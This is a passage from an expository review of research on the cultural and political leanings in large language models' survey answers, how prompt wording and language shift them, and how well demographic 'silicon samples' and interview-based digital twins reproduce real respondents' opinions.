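The lean persisted in the next few models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; expanded for publication in 2024) placed five OpenAI models on a map that political scientists draw from ten survey questions. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The prompt told each model that it was "an average human being", or something similar. All five models were well toward the self-expression end, while their positions between traditional and secular varied without any trend. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the values it expressed as an average human being were roughly those of Finns.

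Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) extended the comparison to GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They asked eight models 144 World Values Survey questions, had each one give a percentage for every option, and used the Wasserstein measure to score how closely the answers matched those of 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt.

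Scores like these are hard to interpret without a baseline, since a country with typical views will be fairly close to almost any sensible set of answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu used the average of human answers across countries as their baseline. DeepSeek-R1 resembled the United States about as closely as that average did, and some rich countries more closely. It resembled most countries less closely than the average did, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. This was also true of Chile, so Chile's high score reflects how typical Chilean opinion is, not a lean toward Chile.

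Writing out percentages is a different task from answering, however. A model might correctly write that 30% of people disagree and still agree every time a user asks. Earlier work by Nicole Meister and colleagues, described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), found that models that could describe a group's spread of opinion often failed to reproduce it when they gave answers one at a time. Recent models may therefore score higher partly because they were asked for percentages, which is the easier task.

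A developer's location can evidently affect a model's answers, but it is a poor guide to whose answers the model will give. China's DeepSeek-R1 had much the same pattern of national scores as GPT-4 and wasn't especially close to Chinese opinion. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested open models from the United States, Poland and China by having them answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education (the next section covers such prompts). None did best on its home country. China's Qwen3-4B had the worst result of any model on any of the three countries, scoring 0.564 on Chinese respondents. It was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may be part of the reason. However, *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot expressed different cultural outlooks.

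### Naming a country, or asking in its language

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues repeated their ten questions with the instruction to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, for 107 countries and territories. This brought the answers closer to the local survey results in 71% of these places with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. The distance from Jordan's survey results fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, so a good deal of error remained.

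For the other 29%, naming the country did nothing or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. The model already matched both countries when prompted to answer as an average human being. The distance also rose outside Europe, from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

Exaggeration is one possible cause, and Durmus and colleagues give a clear example. They asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and mostly answered that it depends on the situation. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, "unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "acceptable" was at 0.5%. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.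 Naming the country moved the model from an answer that understated Russians' disapproval to a stereotype that exaggerated it.

Models can also understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries are close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension, and far from the survey figures. Naming a country in a prompt can therefore exaggerate differences on one question and understate them across many.

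Another remedy is to ask in the local language. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of the people who speak those languages. When the questions were in Russian, its answers were still closer to Americans' than to Russians'. Liu, Kaneko and Chu got better results with eight languages in ten countries. Switching from English to the local language was effective in over 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompt type.

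| Prompt | China, average of 8 models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of 8 models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, changing the prompt's language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. For GPT-5, however, nearly all of the improvement came from naming the country. Once the prompt said "Germany", writing it in German added nothing. GPT-5's gain of 0.06 from naming China is equivalent to moving 18% of the answers to a four-option question one step in the right direction.

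The two results on language are less contradictory than they look. Durmus and colleagues asked which country the model ended up closest to, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked whether its score with the target country went up. A model can move toward Russia and still be nearer to the United States. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also tested more recent models and used the survey's own translations of the questions, whereas Durmus and colleagues had the model translate them. But the languages in the newer study (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese) all have plenty of text online, so its results give little reason to expect the same from Hausa, which has very little.

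*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and concluded that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily reflect the values of its speakers. The language of a prompt can also affect the advice models give. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models that read about a friend's symptoms in English judged the depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, than models that read the same account in Chinese.

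A developer can also retrain the model. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 extra examples, aimed at the five groups of people it had matched worst. Its error fell by 17%, and it matched all five groups better. The people it matched worst were then older Chinese people rather than older Americans.

### When the wording changes the answer

All of this assumes that a model has default answers, which several researchers doubt. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that asks people whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues removed those prompts, none of the ten models they tested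 picked an option every time, and four never picked one. Of 100 replies they read that didn't pick an option, almost all stressed that the model could not hold opinions, and 63 argued both sides.

They then made small changes to the prompts for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that most readily chose an option. Across ten wordings of the same instruction, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its two most distant results were farther apart on the quiz's map than Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the models had to write a blog post or speak on a podcast instead of picking an option, they reversed their majority answer on about a third of the propositions, always from agreeing to disagreeing. Random noise would have produced some reversals in the other direction, so the format seems to push the models toward disagreeing.

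Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they reversed the order of the options on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, or asked for the option's text instead of its number, the average answer often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. They also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model ranked countries when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when one was available.

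They also argue that naming a country in the prompt doesn't work, because models told to answer for one of 15 countries were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. Prompts tuned on real survey answers reduced that ratio to about two. The test is harsher than it looks because a national average is rarely near the end of a scale, while a model that picks a single option often picks one near the end. A single Nigerian's answers would probably also be further from Nigeria's average than Britain's average is.

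Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raise a more fundamental version of the objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024). They put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to about forty models. The models favored options because of their position or label, such as whichever one was marked "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out this bias, the answers were close to random. A model that answers this way will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, as the random answers in the scoring table did.

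This explanation fits some of the OpinionQA results well. The model ada, one of the smallest and weakest, had the highest score for every income bracket and every ideological group. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to speak as members of a group, the other models generally moved closer to that group, but ada did not. The pretrained models may therefore have appeared close to poorer and more moderate Americans more because those Americans' opinions are evenly divided than because the models had learned from their writing.

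Random answering does not explain the post-trained models' results. If a model answered at random, its answers would not depend on the country named in the prompt, so its distance from Jordan could not have fallen from 4.10 to 0.36 units. Nor would it put 99% of its probability on one option, as text-davinci-003 did. Santurkar and colleagues' main results also held when they reordered the options and used other prompts.

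Defenders of the surveys reply that individual answers can change without changing the overall lean. Even in the tests by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on a range of political questionnaires. But if the questionnaires share a format, it may distort their results in the same way. When models answered in free text, most of the reversals that Röttger and colleagues found on economic questions were from left to right.

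The lean toward particular countries has better support. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for every model except GPT-3 and saw no systematic effect from any single wording. Liu, Kaneko and Chu shuffled the options and varied the examples in their prompts, and the national scores before and after these changes correlated at 0.96 or higher for all eight models. This check is weaker than it appears because a random model's scores would be stable too, but their comparison with average human opinion does not have this weakness. The strongest evidence is that the lean toward rich and mostly Western countries appears in next-token probabilities, repeated answers and written percentages, and in models from several companies. An accident of format seems unlikely to produce it every time. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

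A claim about one question is much less secure. A model's answer on whether children owe an ill parent care, or its exact position on a map, could be an accident of the prompt unless it holds across wordings, orders and formats. We also can't infer much from the lean about how the chatbot will respond when the son asks for his letter, because his request isn't multiple choice. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people actually use a model. Here that would mean asking for the letter in many wordings and several languages, and counting how often the chatbot writes it, refuses, or argues for the mother.

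## Simulated populations built from demographic descriptions

A model whose default answers resemble those of Finns may still have learned a good deal about what Jordanians think. Researchers can draw on that knowledge by naming a country in the prompt. They can also describe a person by age, sex, race, education, income and politics, and tell the model to answer a survey as that person. A few thousand of these simulated respondents, with characteristics copied from a real population, make up a silicon sample.

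### The case for silicon samples

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the case for this method in 2023. They argued that a model has many biases, which match the views of many different groups, rather than the single bias people usually assume, such as one toward liberals or the rich. They also argued that a suitable description can elicit any of these biases. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships among ideas, attitudes and backgrounds found in real groups.

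If fidelity is high, researchers can correct for a skewed corpus. Let B be a person's background and V their answer. The share of a population that gives an answer is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The corpus gets P(B) wrong, because people of some backgrounds write far more than others. Researchers can take P(B) from a census or a survey instead, and rely on the model only for P(V | B).

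Reweighting a model's answers by each group's share of the population can correct for how much each group writes, but it can't supply views the model never learned. In Los Angeles, 65% of European Americans and 28% of Korean Americans said the patient should decide about life support. If a population had equal numbers of each group but European Americans wrote 95% of the text, a model that mirrored its corpus would put support for the patient deciding at 63%. If the model had learned both groups' views accurately, asking about each group separately and averaging the answers would give the correct figure, 46.5%. But if it had learned so little about Korean Americans that it put their support at 50%, the average would be 57.5%.

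Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and had it complete a sentence saying whom each respondent had voted for.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the 2020 result. Its estimates were within six points in all three elections, but they showed Donald Trump gaining four points between 2016 and 2020, when he actually lost more than six among the survey's respondents. Its simulated votes correlated with the respondents' votes at 0.90 or higher in each election. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the descriptions included each person's party, which already predicts most American votes.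 The match was poor for independents who leaned toward neither party.

Argyle and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce how opinions fit together. They gave it a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. They then measured the association between each pair of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated and real figures differed by only 0.026 on average. They did not expect GPT-3 to match particular individuals. They proposed using it to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents; one of their studies had cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

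*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that simulations could avoid the difficulty of recruiting a representative sample and the bias caused by people refusing to take part. This is appealing when a leading American panel has a cumulative response rate of 3%.

### Accurate averages, inaccurate relationships

In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues used the same election survey to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT. They created 30 simulated respondents for each of 7,530 real ones and asked the simulated respondents to rate how warmly they felt toward 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 to 100. The simulated averages were fairly close to the real ones, and both samples ranked the groups in much the same order.

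The results were worse within each party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were similarly extreme. Many of these errors were 10 to 20 points. Bisbee and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic, such as age or income, related to warmth when the others were held constant. In 48% of cases the simulated and real estimates differed by more than chance would explain. In about a third of those they had opposite signs, so a characteristic that went with warmer feelings in the simulated data could go with cooler ones in the real data.

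The simulated answers also varied too little, which undermines their use for planning surveys. Suppose a researcher wants a 99% chance of detecting a rise in partisans' hostility to the other side since 2012. Based on the simulated data, the researcher would need only 33 partisans, but based on the real data, they would need nearly ten times as many.

When Bisbee and colleagues removed the political details from the descriptions, the model made much larger errors in predicting feelings toward the parties, ideological groups and some other groups that divide the parties. Keeping only the political details made almost no difference, so age, race, education and income added little accuracy once the model had a person's politics. This helps to explain why the earlier results looked so good, since party is a much better guide to a vote than to feelings about Muslims. The same prompts gave noticeably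 different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated the model.

### A lookup table as the competitor

Accuracy at predicting individuals means little without a comparison, because even a crude method can guess many survey answers correctly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared models with a lookup table. They split each survey's respondents in half and built the table from one half. The table gives the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, which for the United States were education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people matched, the table used a broader group. They tested the table and the models on people from the other half.

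Chen and colleagues used ten questions from the General Social Survey between 2016 and 2024, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the person's answer, and the other asked for the probability of each option, from which they took the most likely option as the prediction. The table shows how far each model's accuracy was above or below that of the lookup, in percentage points.

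| Survey and prompt | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, one answer | −0.3 | −2.6 | −9.3 | −2.1 |
| General Social Survey, probabilities | −0.6 | −0.1 | −7.7 | −0.8 |
| World Values Survey, one answer | −21.8 | −15.2 | −20.9 | −13.9 |
| World Values Survey, probabilities | −13.5 | −11.1 | −21.8 | −12.1 |

No model beat the lookup. On American attitudes the best ones tied with it, at about 59% accuracy, while a standard statistical model fitted to the same survey reached 62%. On values across countries, every model fell 11 to 22 points short of the lookup. (Most of Llama 8B's answers to the probability prompt were unusable, so its figures for that prompt mean little.)

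These results are less damning than they look, partly because of how the answers were scored. Many World Values Survey questions use a ten-point scale, and a model that answers 8 when the person said 9 gets no credit. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the average distance from the person's answer, Llama 70B was off by 1.83 points and the lookup by 1.74, so the models were still worse, but by much less.

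The lookup table also has thousands of real answers to the same question, which a pollster would usually lack. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model playing an individual adds nothing to what the person's demographics already imply. But demographics can predict an answer only after someone has surveyed people and measured how the two are related. If nobody has asked the question, there is no lookup table, and a model that matched one without any survey data would be impressive. The ties on the General Social Survey might be an example, except that the models may have seen the survey's published results in training. The comparison does show that a model is a poor substitute for a survey that already exists.

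### How a topline can be right while the groups are wrong

When Chen and colleagues asked the models for probabilities, the overall distributions of answers on the General Social Survey came very close to the real ones. This overall match is only weak evidence that the distributions for groups within the population are accurate.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In reality, 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes, but a model estimates 95% and 5%. The overall share saying yes is 50% in both cases, so comparing only the overall shares would not reveal the model's error.

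To see the difference, we can split the variance of the answers into a part between groups and a part within them. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and half the population says yes, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The real groups are each 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.1² = 0.01. The share of variance explained by group, which statisticians write as η², is

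η² = variance between groups / total variance = 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%.

In the model, each group is 0.45 from the average, so the share is 0.2025 / 0.25 = 81%. The table also shows two other ways to misrepresent the groups.

| Share saying yes in each group | Topline | Chance that two members of the same group disagree | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (reality) | 50% | 48% | 4% |
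| 95% and 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 81% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 0% |

The second row shows over-determination, which means treating a person's group as a stronger predictor of their opinions than it is. Chen and colleagues found it in both surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the models' was as high as 67%. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks varied only between 13% and 24% across seven political categories, so anyone relying on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the partisan divide.

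Those cases are extreme, and the typical excess was 3 to 14 percentage points of variance, depending on the model, survey and prompt. Some of this excess may be due to sample size, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys and the models' figures from about 100 respondents per question. Even if answers were unrelated to politics, 100 people in seven political categories would show an η² of about 6% by chance. But chance can't explain the largest gaps. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74, with a margin of error of about 13.

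The larger models overstated the importance of groups more than the smaller ones did, both for Claude (Sonnet 4.6 versus Haiku 4.5) and for Llama (70B versus 8B). *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare a quick way of generating silicon samples with a slower one. The quick method was at least as good, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

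Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that models misportray groups and also flatten them, showing less disagreement within a group than its members have. Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the reverse of flattening, but they use "flattening" to mean blurring the differences between groups. If it instead means losing the disagreement within groups, the second row of the table shows both flattening and over-determination. With the topline fixed at 50%, the variance within groups and the variance between them must add up to 0.25, so any decrease within groups is matched by an equal increase between them.

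The two problems can also occur separately. In the last row, almost everyone gives the same answer regardless of group, which is flattening without over-determination. The topline is also wrong, so an ordinary check would catch the problem.

The problem in the second row probably does more harm to people who differ from most of their group. More than a quarter of the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles study wanted the patient to decide about life support. An over-determined simulation would leave out most of them, and a chatbot that worked the same way might assume that a Korean American mother wants her son to make that decision.

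In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the lack of variety to the model's internal processing. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent it. When they ran 500 simulated respondents through a model, the numbers for different respondents spread out in the middle layers and then bunched together in the upper ones, so that people with different descriptions became hard to tell apart. To counter this, they calculate how the model's internal numbers differ for, say, married people, and add that difference back in directly. They also add a little random noise so that people with the same description can differ.

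In tests on the World Values Survey with several open models, adding random noise made the answers more varied and brought their distribution closer to the real one. But noise can restore the right amount of disagreement within a group, such as married women, without reproducing the reasons they disagree or how their opinions on different questions are related.

### Describing a group and simulating its members

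The variety in a model's responses also depends on how researchers get a distribution from it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked for a flip. The models' probabilities for the words "heads" and "tails" were far from the figure in the prompt. The results were much closer to it when the models instead wrote out the probabilities or a sequence of 30 flips.

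The same thing happened with opinions. Meister and colleagues used questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, along with new data on how likely different groups of Americans were to read particular books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real group, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match that group's answers.

| Model | States percentages | Writes 30 answers in a row | Next-token probabilities |
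|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23% | 33% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku | 25% | 31% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 32% | 46% |

Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 36%. Every model does better than that when it states percentages, while next-token probabilities do worse. Researchers sample from next-token probabilities when they run simulated respondents one at a time. A crowd simulated that way with GPT-4 would have been further from the real groups than a crowd that answered at random, although GPT-4 could describe the same groups fairly well.

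Much of GPT-4's error was overconfidence, since a standard adjustment that evens out its probabilities cut the distance from 55% to 27%. The same adjustment barely helped Llama. Some of the distance in the middle column could be due to chance, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be about 12% away from it.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar gap on 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, they had GPT-4o-mini state the percentage of the group that would give each answer and, separately, answer 20 times as a member of the group. The stated percentages were closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680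 cases. When GPT-4o-mini answered as individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times. This sometimes produced a closer match when the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated percentages tended to show too much disagreement.

If a researcher only wants to know how a group divides on a question, asking the model for the percentages usually works better than simulating the group's members. Simulation also lets researchers ask follow-up questions or test how someone responds to a new argument, but these uses depend on the simulated individuals being realistic, which is where the evidence is weakest.

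### Which opinions go together

Percentages for single questions also leave out how opinions are connected. If half of a population supports each of two policies, the same people might support both, or every supporter of one might oppose the other. A politician looking for a compromise would need to know which is the case.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether simulated answers to different survey questions correlate as real ones do. For ten groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives, they calculated the average answer to each of 175 questions from the World Values Survey. For every pair of questions, they measured whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They did the same with answers from the small model Phi-3, then compared the two sets of correlations.

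When Phi-3 was told to answer as a member of each group, the correlations between its answers to different questions matched those in the real survey at 0.158, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random shuffling scored about zero, and two halves of the real survey matched each other at 0.999. OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on posts from Reddit forums where particular groups answer questions, came closer to most groups' answers on individual questions, but its score on correlations was lower, at 0.090.

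These figures come from one small model and ten overlapping groups. They also describe how group averages vary together, which can differ from how opinions go together within a person.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel et al., 2025) examines the second question. Psychologists have found that people who value independence highly tend to value conformity less, and that such patterns recur across many cultures. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about values, to complete in one session as a single person would, and compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. With an ordinary prompt, the models' values did not correlate as people's do. The best results came from telling the model one thing the simulated person cared about, such as obeying all rules and laws, after which its other answers correlated largely as people's do.

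This suggests that the models had learned how values are connected, but needed to know something about a person's values to make use of it. It also explains how GPT-3 did so well in the earlier test of connected opinions, where Argyle and colleagues had supplied eleven of each person's real answers. For someone who wants to simulate a public from a census, this is awkward. A census doesn't record how many people care most about obeying rules, and finding that out is one reason to run a survey of values in the first place. (The next section is about models that do have such records.)

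### Where the estimates are least reliable

Even when models only describe groups, they are less accurate for some groups and topics than for others. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini estimated the average answers of moderates most accurately and those of very conservative people least accurately. Its error was larger for the very conservative than for moderates by 6.5% of the response scale, and larger for the very liberal by 1.3%. Its overall accuracy was about the same for men and women, and for white and non-white Americans, though "non-white" combines groups that may differ greatly.

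The model seemed to do better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. Gong and colleagues inferred this indirectly, from numerical features of the questions' wording, so it is tentative. One possible reason is that Americans write a lot about these subjects and their opinions on them follow ideology closely. If so, a stereotype would be a fairly good guide to opinions on these subjects but a poor guide to opinions on banks.

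Gong and colleagues could account for about half of the variation in the errors in the stated percentages, using only the question's wording, the group and the type of prompt. They tested this on questions they had held back. A pollster could therefore use a model where the expected error is small and interview people where it is large. Gong and colleagues could not predict the errors of simulated individuals at all. The survey's results also came out seven months before the end of GPT-4o-mini's training data, so the model may have been trained on them and might be less accurate on a new question.

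Differences between countries are harder for models. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The survey measured six values (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) on a scale from one to five. The researchers asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated every question ten times (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

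The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about these values overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. According to the abstract of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, the models generally overestimated care and underestimated purity.

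The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. The models still underestimated non-Western populations, even when prompted in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu. Data from a different morality questionnaire, covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern. Estimates seemed more accurate for countries with a freer press. Similarly, Kazemi and colleagues found large errors for countries with less political freedom.

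The human data also have weaknesses. The main survey was online, so its respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries, and the researchers adjusted only for age and sex. People in some countries are also more likely to choose the top of any rating scale. This tendency could explain some of the apparent difference in overall moral concern, but it less easily explains errors that vary from one value to another.

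These questions were about the average person, whom models otherwise describe better than they simulate individuals. A silicon sample of the whole world would rely on the same knowledge to simulate Nigerians and Moroccans, and including them in proportion to their countries' populations would only give the errors more weight.

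## Models given detailed records of real people

A demographic description might tell a model that a woman is eighty, widowed and Korean American, but not that she spent a month watching her sister on a ventilator. If such descriptions are too thin to predict people's opinions, an obvious fix is to give the model more data from real people. Researchers can put a person's interview or past survey answers into the prompt to create a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on that person's detailed records. They can train a model further on survey results, so that it learns how a wide range of groups answered many different questions. They can also ask a small sample of people a question and use their answers to correct a larger set of simulated answers.

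### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on social issues. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, then gave a model each person's transcript and had it answer the rest as that person.

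The first version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, that is a normalized figure, not the share of answers the model got right. It comes from a division:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later.

If people repeat 80% of their answers, a normalized accuracy of 85% means that the model matches 68% of them. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a model can't be expected to match an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But it also raises the scores of methods that use no information about the person. The table uses results from an updated version of the study, in which the model was Claude Opus 5.5. The last column puts each method on a scale from 0%, for giving everyone the sample's most common answer, to 100%, for matching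 people's own consistency.

| Method | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer already yields a normalized score of 75%, so the last column is a better guide to what the interview contributes than the normalized score of 87%. The interview closes about half the gap between 75% and a perfect score, a large improvement on demographics, which add almost nothing.

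A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who would say yes nine times out of ten repeats her answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. Its normalized accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by her consistency, would be about 110%.

Much of what the interview adds is information that bears fairly directly on the survey questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of answers, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well.

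The records also reduced over-determination. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in the real sample, 0.57 among simulated respondents with only demographic descriptions, and 0.38 among those with interviews and survey answers. The spread of answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. Both gaps between simulated and real respondents shrank by more than half.

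The full records did not improve the model's predictions of people's choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the full records and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values translate into behavior when something is at stake. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds equity in it.

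### The same people, asked something else

A harder test is to build twins from one set of questions and try them on quite different ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with the people in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, asked it the same new questions, and compared person and twin on 164 outcomes that they had publicly specified in advance.

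Their measure of accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who score higher on an outcome have twins who also score higher.

| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
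| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding full records to demographics made no significant difference to the model's accuracy, but it did improve the correlation between the model's answers and people's own. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. With only demographic descriptions, the model might answer 3 for both. With full records, it might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts them in the right order.

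Even the twins' averages were poor. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the researchers calculate that surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people would give an estimate about as close.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. This analysis was exploratory, so the five are leads more than confirmed findings. The twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of demographics-only respondents than to those of the people they imitated, which the researchers interpret as stereotyping. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more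 acceptance of hiring by algorithm. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed, often showing perfect knowledge where people made mistakes.

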